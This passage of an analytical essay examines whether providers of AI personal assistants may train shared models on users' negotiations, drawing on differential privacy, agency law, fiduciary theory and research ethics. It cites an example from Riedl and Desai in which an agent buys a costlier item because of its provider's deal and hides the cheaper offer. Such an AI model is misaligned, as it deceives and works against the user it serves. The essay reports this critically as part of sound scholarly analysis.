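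The privacy guarantee in Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, covers everything a user contributes instead of single sequences. In 2024, Google reported more than thirty Gboard models for predicting text, with ε between about 1 and 14. Strong protection for each user is therefore practical in a real product. But these models are tiny compared with a personal assistant, and predicting the next word is much easier than negotiating a lease, so Gboard gives little idea of how much the same protection would impair an assistant that has to reason about contracts.

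### Federated learning

Gboard also uses federated learning, which leaves the raw data on people's devices. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on its owner's typing and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights. A server averages the changes from many phones to update the shared model, then starts another round. A method called secure aggregation can hide each phone's contribution from the server, revealing only the total.

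These two techniques guard against different leaks. Differential privacy limits what a finished model can reveal, not who can open the training data, so it would not have kept OpenAI's agents away from the images. Federated learning might have, because users' pictures would not have been collected centrally. But federated learning alone does not stop the finished model from memorising data from someone's phone, so Gboard combines the two. The combination would suit a personal assistant less well, because much of what an assistant handles already passes through the provider's servers.

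### Why the rent loss remains

Neither technique would save Ana her $480. Federated learning would keep the tenants' conversations on their phones, but it is designed to train a shared model on their combined updates, so the model would still learn how tenants bargain.

With differential privacy, the calculation is simple enough to do directly. Suppose the provider has to estimate the share of its 100,000 tenants who accept $1,080. Changing one tenant's record can move that share by at most 1/100,000. A standard way to achieve a given ε is to add random noise with a typical size of

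1 / (100,000 × ε).

With ε = 0.1, a strict limit, the noise is about 0.01 percentage points. The landlord's agent would get an estimate of roughly 85.01% or 84.99% and still hold out, because it does so whenever the estimate is above 68%. To make the estimate too unreliable to use, the noise would have to be about 17 percentage points, which requires an ε of about 0.00006. At that level the pool would be nearly useless to everyone, including the tenants whose assistants had learned from it how to get a refund.

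Google made a similar point when it released VaultGemma. The model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide one that appears in many. Ana's limit appears in only one sequence, while tenants' readiness to accept $1,080 appears in thousands of conversations. Differential privacy works as intended here, because it is meant to let people learn about a population without learning about any one member. It doesn't prevent others from using what they learn about the population against a member of it.

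The same limit restricts how much Ana can gain from her own contribution. If the model must come out nearly the same with or without her data, it must also serve her nearly as well without it. If the shared model would fail at 40% of her tasks without her record, then under a limit of ε for each user, adding her record can't reduce her failure rate below e^−ε × 40%, again leaving δ aside.

| ε for each user | Most an outsider's 50% suspicion can rise to | Highest success rate her own record could give her |
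|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 85.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.99% |

The table gives upper limits, and one record among millions would normally benefit Ana far less, even without privacy protection. A strict ε guarantees that the benefit is small. A provider that promises Ana strong privacy therefore can't also tell her that sharing her record will noticeably improve the shared model for her. The provider can still improve her service through saved memory, because the limit applies only to the shared model.

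Users with rare needs lose the most from this. If only ten people have leases with unusual clauses, and ε is 0.01 for each user, their combined ε is ten times that, or 0.1. Their success rate could then rise from 60% to no more than 63.8%, however much the ten of them shared. The ninety with ordinary leases face a similar restriction with so few users, but millions of users would provide enough ordinary leases for the model to learn from, and might never provide enough unusual ones.

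## What does the law of loyalty say about learning from clients?

Ana could have hired a lawyer to deal with her landlord. A good tenants' lawyer has handled hundreds of leases and learned when landlords bluff and which arguments persuade them. She uses those lessons for every later client. She never asked the earlier clients for permission to learn from their cases, and nobody thinks she betrayed them. This is the best comparison a provider can use to defend training on its users' records, because it suggests that an adviser can learn from all her clients and still be loyal to each of them.

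The comparison works only if the provider takes the same kind of thing from Ana's record as the lawyer takes from a case. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, limits what they may carry over from one client to the next.

### Skill and confidences

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out these rules. The institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements that summarise judge-made law, and US courts often follow them. Here, the agent is a person or company, and the principal is whoever the agent acts for.

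Section 8.01 requires an agent to be loyal to the principal in all matters connected with their relationship. Section 8.03 bars an agent from dealing with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one, in a transaction connected with that relationship. Section 8.05 bars an agent from using the principal's property, or using or communicating the principal's confidential information, "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party". Section 8.06 sets the conditions under which the principal's consent excuses conduct that would otherwise break these rules.

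None of these sections mentions skill. A better sense of timing in a negotiation is neither property nor confidential information, so section 8.05 does not seem to cover it. The rules for former agents support this reading. An online textbook from Boise State University explains that former agents may compete with the people they once served, unless a contract forbids it, but may not use confidential information from the old job. The freedom to compete would be of little use if they could not use the skills they gained there.

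Ana's two jobs produced lessons on both sides of this line, and some that are hard to place.

| Lesson from Ana's record | Could a lawyer use it for another client? |
|---|---|
| Send proof of return before asking for a supervisor | Yes, because it is a way of working and reveals nothing about Ana |
| This phone company gives in at the second request | Probably, because it concerns the opponent, unless Ana still has a claim that wider use of the tactic would spoil |
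| Ana would pay up to $1,620 because of her son's school | No, and removing her name would probably not help, since the rule covers use as well as disclosure |
| Tenants with children at a nearby school will usually pay more to stay | Unclear, because experienced lawyers know such things, but the lesson is made of many clients' confidences |

Because section 8.05 covers use, an agent can break it without disclosing anything. A provider that trains on Ana's $1,620 to improve its product is arguably using her information for its own purposes. The provider could reply that the lawyer also uses everything she remembers. But the lawyer cannot avoid learning as she works, while the provider makes a separate decision to copy Ana's file into a training set after finishing her job. In that respect, the provider looks more like a law firm that compiles its clients' files into a negotiation manual and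 sells it to landlords than like a lawyer gaining experience.

### Where the comparison weakens

Lawyers tend to remember the gist of a case and forget the figures, whereas a provider keeps the actual text, sometimes for years, and models occasionally reproduce their training data. A model that repeated Ana's words to a stranger would be communicating her confidential information, which section 8.05 plainly forbids an agent to do. But a provider could also follow a stricter rule than any lawyer could, because it can keep Ana's limit in her private memory and leave it out of training, while a lawyer cannot unlearn one client's limit before meeting the next.

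Scale is harder for the law to deal with. A lawyer who has represented 300 tenants has a rough sense of how much rent people like Ana will accept. In the earlier rent example, the provider had records from 100,000 tenants and could estimate that 85% would accept a higher rent. Each tenant's record barely affects that figure, so no single tenant can show that using her information made a difference. Agency law applies to one principal's information at a time and has no obvious rule for a harm that appears only across thousands of uses.

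A duty of loyalty could instead govern how a company uses a general pattern on a customer, wherever the pattern came from. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) quotes an example from the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. The retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant, found that they disliked coupons that revealed this, and hid the coupons among irrelevant ones so that the women would use them. Hartzog and Richards consider this legal in the United States but clearly disloyal, even if it injured nobody. Target was serving only itself, whereas the provider in the rent example would be using a pattern for one customer against another, and might owe loyalty to both.

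A provider also differs from a lawyer in what it owns. It can copy its model without limit and sell it to everyone at once, whereas a lawyer's experience is hers alone and she can serve only so many clients. Section 8.02 bars an agent from using its position to obtain a material benefit from a third party, and one could argue that other customers' subscriptions are such a benefit if Ana's record helped to win them. But a lawyer also attracts clients and raises her fees because of past cases, and nobody asks her to give back the extra income. Ownership alone is therefore a weak reason to treat the provider differently, though it matters more when the customers buying what the model learned from Ana are the people she has to bargain with.

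Suppose Ana and her landlord both use assistants from the same provider, and a court treats the provider as the agent of both. Section 8.03 would forbid the provider to act for the landlord against Ana without valid consent. Section 8.06 would require it to deal fairly with each, to tell each that it acts for the other, and to disclose any other facts it knows that would reasonably affect their judgment. Taken literally, that duty to disclose would require the provider to tell the landlord about Ana's $1,620 limit, which section 8.05 forbids. But section 8.06 also lets a principal indicate that he does not wish to know such facts, so Ana and the landlord could each agree in advance not to learn the other's limit.

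Auction houses already face a mild version of this conflict. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an auctioneer who sells a painting for its owner while also bidding for an absent buyer who has left a maximum price. A skilful auctioneer works out the opening price and bidding increments in advance so that the bid at that maximum falls to the absent buyer, not to a rival in the room. The auctioneer does this by planning a single sale, but a provider would need a rule that its software could apply to every negotiation in which it serves both sides.

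Section 8.03 still would not cover the landlord who gained $480 from other tenants' finished negotiations. Section 8.04 is broader in one respect, because it forbids an agent from assisting the principal's competitors while the relationship lasts. Read strictly, it could stop the provider from helping anyone else who wanted the same flat as Ana. Few people would want that rule for a service with millions of users, so the provider would have to rely on its users' consent.

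### Consent, and contracts that avoid the need for it

Under section 8.06, a principal's consent counts only if the agent seeks it in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the material facts it knows or should know would affect her judgment. She must also consent to a specific act or to a type of act she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), UK law also lets the parties agree to depart from an agent's duty of loyalty, but the duty remains a strong default.

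DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, compares this consent to consent to an intentional injury. It is valid only if the person is actually willing for that conduct to occur. Hiring an agent doesn't show willingness to accept whatever the agent may later do. For Ana, a training setting comes closer to the required consent than a clause in the general terms of service. But if landlords use the same model, knowing that might well affect her judgment, so a setting that omits it could fail the test.

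A provider could also try to avoid the test by relying on DeMott's distinction between consent to disloyalty and an agreement about the scope of the agent's role. For example, a stockbroker who lends a client money acts as a lender, and may sell the client's shares when the loan agreement allows it, even if the sale hurts the client. An agreement about scope can bind the client even when the other side has not disclosed every material fact.

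In *Kohler v. Leslie Hindman* (1996), the owners of a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau gave it to an auction house to sell. Before the sale, the auction house privately promised a collector that he could return the painting if an expert later rejected the attribution. He bought the painting, an expert rejected the attribution, and he returned it. The owners did not know about the promise, which arguably harmed them. But their contract gave the auction house "sole discretion" to cancel a sale if it thought the sale had created legal liability over authenticity. The court held that this discretion also covered a conditional promise to cancel, and that the auction house had no duty to tell the owners about the promise.

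A provider's terms might similarly describe the negotiation as work for Ana and the later use of her record as the provider's own right. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this. The auction house was using a power over sales, whereas training uses what Ana told the assistant in confidence so that it could do its job. Lange adds that fiduciary law typically enforces an undertaking to act for someone even if the contract disclaims it. A provider would be unwise to rely on wording alone, though Ana could not be sure that the strict rules on consent would protect her.

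### Who would owe the duty

The argument so far has assumed that Ana has an agent in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's official comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, Ana's assistant is legally a tool, like her calculator. The comment applies only "at present", and some scholars already reject it. One possible compromise is to apply agency law more fully as software becomes more autonomous.

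Putting the duty on the software would achieve little. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no assets with which to pay a judgment. Kolt notes that the usual incentives for human agents, such as a share of the profits or the threat of a penalty, have no obvious effect on a program that does not pursue money. Programming it to pursue money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

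The provider is a better candidate, but the courts might not treat it as Ana's agent either. In *Johnson v. Priceline* (2013), customers named the price they would pay for a hotel room. If Priceline found a room for less, it kept the difference without disclosing this. An agent who did this would be in breach, but the court held that Priceline was not an agent, because customers had no control over the booking once they had made a bid. Ana has more control than those customers, since she can stop or redirect her assistant in the middle of a negotiation, but she has no such control over the company that trains it.

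For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that judge-made law will impose a duty of loyalty on developers and the companies that offer their agents to the public. They want Congress to create one, modelled on a 1974 employee benefits law that makes companies fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. A provider would then owe Ana loyalty only for the tasks she delegated. The duty would apply first in areas such as health care and finance. A draft Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, contains a narrower ban on agents that benefit their providers to the user's detriment.

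Their requirement of informed consent for model training would cover everything the provider collects during those tasks. This is stricter than agency law, under which a lawyer needs no permission to learn that proof of return should come first. The stricter rule makes sense if the provider must process the whole file to extract the harmless lesson, but less sense where the provider can separate the lesson from the rest of the file, as with the shared procedures in Hu and colleagues' ShareMem system.

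Kolt takes a similar view of training, listing the use of confidential information to train new models that the user did not request as one way AI agents fail to serve their users, alongside its use for personalised marketing. Kolt also suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, under which agents would have to explain how their actions promote the user's interests. A provider would find it hard to show that pooled training does so if Ana could get most of the benefit from saved memory.

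Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, concentrate on what the assistant does during a task. In their example, a user asks for an item under $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it from another seller for $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn of the cheaper offer, so a test of helpfulness would not catch the problem. This can happen because these systems let a platform add instructions that the user never sees. Rules that OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 ranked a platform's instructions above the user's. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents for loyalty as well as for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but they leave open who would be liable for a disloyal agent.

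In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying rules for human agents directly to software. They treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent by technical means. This approach suits confidential information, because a system can keep one user's facts away from another's assistant whether or not a court would call anyone an agent. It helps less with a pattern drawn from thousands of tenants, because agency law is unclear on whether learning such a pattern is a harm.

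Aguirre and colleagues also treat loyalty as a matter of design, calling an AI system loyal to the degree that its makers have minimised conflicts of interest, made the remaining ones transparent and given priority to the user's interests. They consider disclosure insufficient because companies can bury a notice in terms that nobody reads. Under their criteria, designers should remove clear conflicts, let users or auditors inspect the system's goals, and preferably let users adjust trade-offs such as price against privacy. These criteria mostly concern how the assistant behaves towards its user, so an assistant could meet them during Ana's negotiation and its provider could still breach the rule on confidential information a month later.

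### What a provider would owe under Lange's account

Lange derives a fiduciary duty for providers without relying on agency law. A relationship can become fiduciary as it develops, if one party undertakes to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on that undertaking. A provider can give this undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive to the user's interests. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant can meet this test in ordinary use, once someone has relied on it for months and entrusted it with personal details.

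The provider then owes the user loyalty, as already defined, and duties of care, good faith and candour. Care requires the provider to judge competently and to try to learn what it needs to know to do so. Good faith limits the purposes for which it may change the assistant. Candour requires it to disclose the facts the user needs to protect herself.

For Lange, whether a provider is loyal depends on what it optimises. Training on signals that track users' benefit creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings track that benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the provider leaves a known fault in place to protect engagement. Optimising engagement measures tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start, even if no user comes to harm.

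A provider must eliminate such a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that the commercial interest does not shape its decisions about users. Lange suggests separating the teams responsible for engagement from those designing the assistant's behaviour, having outsiders review the training, and recording the company's reasons for each decision. If neither step works, the provider must stop the activity. Lange expects neutralisation to be harder here than in finance, where an adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice. In a commercial assistant, the engagement measure may be closely tied to the training target.

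Lange applies this order to engagement, but it would also fit pooled learning. A provider could eliminate the conflict in Ana's rent negotiation by learning from her record only for her own benefit. It could try to neutralise the conflict by removing tenants' limits from the data before training, or by keeping lessons from tenants out of landlords' assistants. If landlords still gained an advantage from what tenants had confided, the provider would have to stop training on rent negotiations. It could still learn from disputed phone bills, where this conflict hardly arises.

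The duty of care, however, is a reason to learn from users. Some harms build up over weeks, as when an assistant reinforces a user's delusions or someone comes to depend on it in place of other people. The user sees one conversation at a time and may notice nothing, while the provider can see the pattern across many users. Lange argues that a provider breaches this duty if it could detect such a pattern and doesn't, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. A provider therefore can't be faithful to Ana by refusing to learn anything from its users as a group.

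A provider also can't escape this duty by building a system that hides the evidence. According to Lange, it may choose a design that limits monitoring to protect privacy, but not to avoid finding out what it has a duty to know. Because this distinction depends on the provider's reasons, Lange wants documented procedures and independent reviewers who can check its claims about cost. Monitoring also has a drawback for users, because the provider must observe them more closely.

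This gives providers a strong argument for some collective learning, but it covers less than they might want. Searching conversations for signs of harm serves the people in them, and a provider can do that without also using the conversations to train a better negotiator. If it does train one, the duty of care doesn't excuse it from keeping Ana's confidences.

Pooled learning also raises a problem of good faith, because it changes the assistant that Ana already uses. Lange considers a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. Even if the developer is right and announces the change in advance, it has imposed its own view of their good on people who signed up for something else. This objection doesn't apply to changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse. Ana could raise a similar complaint if training on other tenants made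 her assistant quicker to settle, even if nobody at the company intended the change. Lange would not ban such updates, but would expect the company to review them and, where possible, offer users a choice.

### The duty to shareholders

Before today's assistants existed, the law professor Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries". Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients special duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, and Balkin argued that companies should owe similar duties to the people whose personal data they gather.

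The best-known reply is Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). In a passage quoted in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they argue that the model could solve only a small fraction of the problems with online platforms, and only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", undermining basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. If a company earns its money from users' data, its directors can't put users first without giving up some of the shareholders' income, and a duty weak enough to leave that income untouched would hardly be a duty of loyalty. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, likewise finds the model's supporters vague about how a company could serve both users and shareholders.

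Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that companies in health care and finance already owe duties to patients and clients, which coexist with their duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Erickson similarly observes that law firms and medical practices manage to meet their own duties, though they could have called them unworkable. A statute would also help, because directors don't owe shareholders profits that depend on breaking the law. These replies show that a company can operate under both duties, but they are more convincing for a provider funded by subscriptions, as a clinic is funded by fees, than for one that depends on advertising. Directors would also still have strong reason to read the duty to users as narrowly as the law allows.

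Khan and Pozen also worry that the fiduciary label will make people complacent about large platforms' power and less willing to regulate them directly. Lange responds by limiting the claim to assistants that people use over long periods and presenting fiduciary duties as an addition to regulation and competition policy. Lange also concedes that a developer might adopt some of the recommended measures, declare itself compliant and leave the conflict in place.

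Neither side of this dispute addresses the conflict between Ana and her landlord. Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work. Balkin's comparison with doctors and lawyers does not settle them, because a lawyer can turn away a client whose interests conflict with those of an existing client. Boine lists conflicts between users separately from conflicts with the fiduciary's own interests. Even a charity with no shareholders could face them if it ran the assistant. If the law made it a fiduciary for all its users, it would owe the landlord the same loyalty it owed Ana.

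## Is learning from users research or part of the service?

Medicine has long had ethics rules for professionals who serve one person while learning for the sake of others. In the US, these rules divide doctors' work into research and practice, and put strict conditions on research. By those standards, a provider that treated training on Ana's record as research would normally need approval from an independent committee and Ana's informed consent, but it would need neither if the training were just part of running the service.

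### Where the line comes from

The *Belmont Report* defines practice as interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as activity that tests a hypothesis or supports conclusions in order "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The commission needed this distinction to decide which activities an independent body should review. It was thinking of the Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left poor Black men without effective treatment to follow the course of syphilis. Unlike a patient in ordinary care, a research subject can't assume that the doctor is trying to help her, so someone else has to look after her interests.

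Novelty alone doesn't make something research. A doctor who departs from standard treatment because she thinks it will help her patient is still practising medicine, although the commission wanted radically new procedures to be formally studied early. Similarly, if Ana's assistant sends the phone company a formal notice of complaint because her case seems to call for one, that is practice, even if no assistant has done it before. Sending the same notice because the assistant's provider wants to know how phone companies react would be research, though Ana would see the same message either way.

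If any part of an activity is research, the whole activity should go to review. In the United States, institutional review boards do this. They must check that researchers have kept risks low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the value of the knowledge. Subjects must also receive enough information, understand it and agree freely. The commission suggested that they should get more information than patients do, because they are volunteering for something their own care doesn't require. Boards can waive consent for some low-risk studies.

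Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a segregation model because it treats research and practice as separate sets of activities. But the commission recognised that the two often happen together. Pooled learning mixes them in an unusual way, since a conversation can be practice while Ana is having it and be used for something else a month later.

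### Why US research rules rarely reach companies

The Common Rule turns these principles into regulations that bind researchers. It defines research as "a systematic investigation", including development, testing and evaluation, that aims at generalizable knowledge (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). A large product test could easily fit that description. The rule excludes four kinds of activity, but improving a commercial product is not among them. Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* lists the four as certain journalism and scholarship, public health surveillance, criminal justice work and national security operations.

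Most company work falls outside the rule because it governs research that federal agencies conduct or support. As Health Information & the Law explains, nobody may spend federal funds on human subjects research that doesn't meet the rule's requirements. A provider that studies its own users with its own money doesn't need a board's approval, with some exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, and Maryland applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

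Even with federal funding, much pooled learning would fall outside the Common Rule, which protects people only if a researcher intervenes in their lives, interacts with them or uses private information that identifies them. A university could therefore often train a model on conversations like Ana's without her consent, once someone had removed the identifying details. It could not so easily randomise how an assistant handles her rent negotiation, because that would be an intervention.

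### The case for calling it research

Sparrow and colleagues argue that the label "research" should apply much more widely in medicine. They consider AI systems that keep learning after hospitals start using them. Regulators have mostly approved "locked" systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and the debate about systems that keep learning has centred on how to approve a device that will change after approval. Sparrow and colleagues think an earlier question is whether the learning is research on the patients who supply the data.

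One argument for treating this learning as research starts with the system's original training. Some bioethicists already class training a medical model on patients' records as research. Learning after release applies the same process to newer records, so it is hard to see why it should stop being research once a hospital starts using the system.

They then argue that a patient benefits from what the system has learned from other people, but in most cases would benefit just as much if it learned nothing from her. The purpose of using her data must therefore be to improve the general model for later patients. Using her data this way fits the Belmont definition of research, even if nobody can say exactly which hypothesis the model is testing.

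Learning from a patient also involves her with people who aren't treating her, such as the system's manufacturer. The system improves as more people use it, so the manufacturer has a reason to encourage its use on patients who don't need it. That reason is strongest for patients with rare conditions, because the system learns most from their data. The manufacturer might also improve the system by excluding patients it could have helped.

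Sparrow and colleagues argue that patients need the same protection as research subjects, partly because this learning can put them at risk. A system can pick up false associations or lose old abilities in an update. Even an improvement can mislead a doctor who remembers how the system used to behave and trusts it too little. Hospitals may also order extra tests just to label the data. Even without these risks, the patient would be dealing with someone whose main aim is to learn, which is a different relationship from the one she has with her doctor.

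They make an exception for learning that serves only the same patient, as when a device learns to predict its wearer's seizures. The exception no longer applies if what the device learns also improves other people's devices, even through federated learning. This matches the distinction between private adaptation and pooled learning. On this view, Ana's saved memory is part of the service, and training the shared model on her conversations is research.

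The argument about who benefits applies well to personal assistants, because Ana would have gained just as much from the phone bill test if the provider had tested only other people. The argument from original training is weaker outside medicine, because a company can describe training a model as building a product and few people would object. The incentive to enrol people may be stronger than in medicine. A patient's doctor can decide that she doesn't need the device, whereas Ana's provider decides for itself how hard to press her to connect her email or hand over another job.

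The timing of updates matters less than it might seem, because the purpose of the learning is the same. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* separates systems that update almost in real time, as Cursor's code editor nearly does, from those that developers retrain periodically in batches. Retraining in batches reduces the risk by giving the provider time to test the new model before release.

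Sparrow and colleagues argue that if each hospital's copy of a system learned only from local patients, the copies would diverge, so designers may prefer to pool the data and keep every copy identical. Aggregation bias will then leave some patients with worse care after an update. Research subjects often accept risks with no prospect of personal benefit, but Sparrow and colleagues think it is very hard to justify asking people to contribute to research that will probably make care worse for people like them. The ten users with unusual leases would be in that position if their records helped train an assistant that gave everyone short answers.

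### Trainees and perpetual research

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several replies in 2024. One, listed on ELSIhub, is subtitled "Not human subjects research, not research at all". Binkley, Meda and de Lara (2024), in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS*, raise the possibility that the learning is both research and quality improvement. Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, reject that classification but still want new regulation.

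The word "perpetual" describes a real difficulty for Sparrow and colleagues. A trial normally has a protocol, an end date and a result, so a review board knows what it is approving. On their view, users of a system that never stops learning would be research subjects for as long as they used it.

Researchers can still run open-ended studies. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* points out that for more than 30 years, some early-stage drug trials have updated their treatment assignments after each new result, and it proposes a similar approach for medical AI. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* proposes that review boards require a monitoring plan for systems that keep learning. The plan would set out what the researchers will measure and how often, who must act on problems, and which results would pause or end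 the study. Nothing in such a plan is specific to medicine, so a provider of personal assistants could write one too.

Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of a Boston teaching hospital, would treat a learning system less like a device and more like a trainee doctor working under a senior one, according to *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024). The trainee and the system can both be wrong or biased, and both change with experience.

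This comparison also counts against the claim that learning must be research if the patient would do as well without it. By that standard, most medical training would be research, because a patient would usually be treated just as well by a junior doctor who learned nothing from the case. Yet when the doctor uses what she learned on later patients, nobody says that she enrolled the first patient in a study.

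Sparrow and colleagues could answer that the trainee's main purpose is to treat the patient, while a model's designers collect her data to improve the model. That is a real difference, but teaching hospitals also arrange care partly so that trainees learn from it. A clearer difference is that a senior doctor who knows the patient can overrule the trainee. When a provider retrains an assistant, no comparable supervisor knows Ana's case, so a provider that relied on Weiss's comparison would have to supply some equivalent supervision.

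### The case against the distinction

DeCamp and Kao (2024), in *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research*, ask whether treating adaptive machine learning as research is the right remedy for the problems it raises. Kass, Faden and colleagues (2013), in *The Research-Treatment Distinction*, had already argued that the distinction between research and treatment was a poor way to decide which medical activities need ethical oversight. One of those colleagues, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, was a chief architect of the *Belmont Report*, according to The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013).

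Kass and her co-authors argue that labeling an activity research does not show how risky it is or how much it burdens patients. A study comparing two common drugs needs review even if it requires nothing of patients beyond their usual appointments, while a doctor can prescribe a poorly tested combination of drugs without asking any committee. The rules therefore require close scrutiny of some harmless studies and leave much of ordinary care unexamined.

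The label can also distort what hospitals do. In Relias Media's *Call to revamp ethical framework on human research*, Faden warns that people may choose weaker study designs to keep a project from looking like research. They may also keep useful results to themselves, so others have to repeat the work. Overworked boards spend time on unproblematic studies, which leaves less time for dangerous ones.

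Faden and colleagues define a learning activity as one that involves delivering care or using personal health information, with the aim of learning how to improve care. They proposed judging each learning activity by its own risks and benefits, whatever its label. Their framework also places obligations on patients.

The phone bill example shows why this is attractive. A rule that covered only research would send the test, which has an expected loss of 20 refunds, to a review board. But it would let the provider release the new approach to everyone untested, with an expected loss a thousand times as large.

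Brody and Miller (2013), in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, reply that a health system can learn from its patients and still keep research distinct from clinical practice. They argue that oversight has to consider the relationship between the people involved as well as the risk. A doctor can ask a patient to trust that her care is for her own good, but an investigator who asked for the same trust would mislead her.

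This objection holds even when the stakes are low. Ana's expected loss may be only $3.60 when her assistant tries the new approach, but she may still care that it wasn't trying to get her the best result. A provider could combine the two positions by letting the size of the risk determine how much review a project needs, while treating any change of purpose as something that matters to the user in its own right.

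### Facebook and Koko

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether emotions spread through written posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For some users, the software held back a share of friends' posts with positive words, and for others, a share of those with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being held back, depending on the user. For control groups, it held back a comparable share of posts at random.

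When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it showed people fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

Kramer and colleagues counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its review board did not need to approve the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. It accepted that the Common Rule did not apply to a private company, but said Facebook's practices might not have fully met the rule's principles on consent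 and opting out.

Facebook's experiment was plainly research by the Belmont definition, since it used random assignment to test a general claim about human beings. The average effect was tiny, but the average doesn't measure how a sadder feed affected someone who was already depressed. Facebook also chose which posts people saw before and after the experiment. If it had permanently hidden some sad posts to keep people on the site longer, it would have affected far more people, and probably few would have raised research ethics. That supports Kass and her co-authors' complaint about unexamined practice.

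Koko, an online service where volunteers send supportive messages to people in distress, is harder to classify. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that volunteers had used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to help write about 30,000 messages to around 4,000 people. Volunteers could edit or discard the drafts. Recipients rated these messages higher than messages that volunteers wrote on their own, and response times fell by half. But once recipients learned that a machine had helped, Morris wrote, the messages stopped working, and Koko withdrew the feature.

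The Hastings Center's *ChatGPT in the Clinic?* objects that Koko put people into a study without their consent or a chance to opt out, and did not give them the human contact they came for. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it. But the option he described was for the volunteers who wrote the messages. Recipients' reaction when they learned of the machine's role also suggests that at least some had not understood it.

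Koko's trial looks more like quality improvement than Facebook's does, because Koko wanted to give faster and better support on its own service, not to test a theory about human emotion. But calling the trial quality improvement would not have made it any safer for the recipients, and it was arguably more troubling than Facebook's because they were in distress and the change affected the support they had asked for.

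### Who people think the learning is for

Patients in trials often misunderstand why they are getting a particular treatment. The therapeutic misconception is the belief that a study is designed around one's own needs. *False Hopes and Best Data* (Appelbaum et al., 1987) describes interviews with 80 psychiatric patients who had joined trials. Researchers had assigned them to treatments at random, but 55 did not understand the basis for the assignment. Thirty-two said it would depend on their therapeutic needs.

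Ana would make the same mistake if the provider randomly chose the formal notice for her phone bill and she assumed that her assistant had picked it to suit her case. Her mistake would be more understandable than the patients', because they had agreed to join a study, while an assistant can carry out a randomised test in what looks like an ordinary conversation. The misconception is therefore probably common among users in such tests, but only a survey could establish how common. A provider could ask people in a randomised test why they thought the assistant had acted as it did.

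Ana might make a related mistake about the training setting, leaving it on because she thinks it will teach the assistant about her. Saved memory makes this easy to believe, since the assistant does remember her landlord. OpenAI's wording, "Improve the model for everyone", gives a fair idea of who benefits, but a user could still take "everyone" to mean that her own contribution will noticeably help her. Ana would be wrong about what happens to the record later but right that the assistant was trying to help her during the conversation, so her error is milder than the one patients make in a trial.

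Labelling the training as research would not correct either belief. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, write that consent forms for clinical research often allow later use of participants' data but probably seldom mention training AI. They expect that most participants don't know about this use and that some would be upset to learn of it.

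### Sorting the kinds of pooled learning

Providers would find quality improvement the most convenient category. Sparrow and colleagues quote a definition of it as using data systematically to improve care immediately "in particular settings". For example, a ward might try a new hand-washing reminder and count infections. Hospitals often run such projects without the review that research requires.

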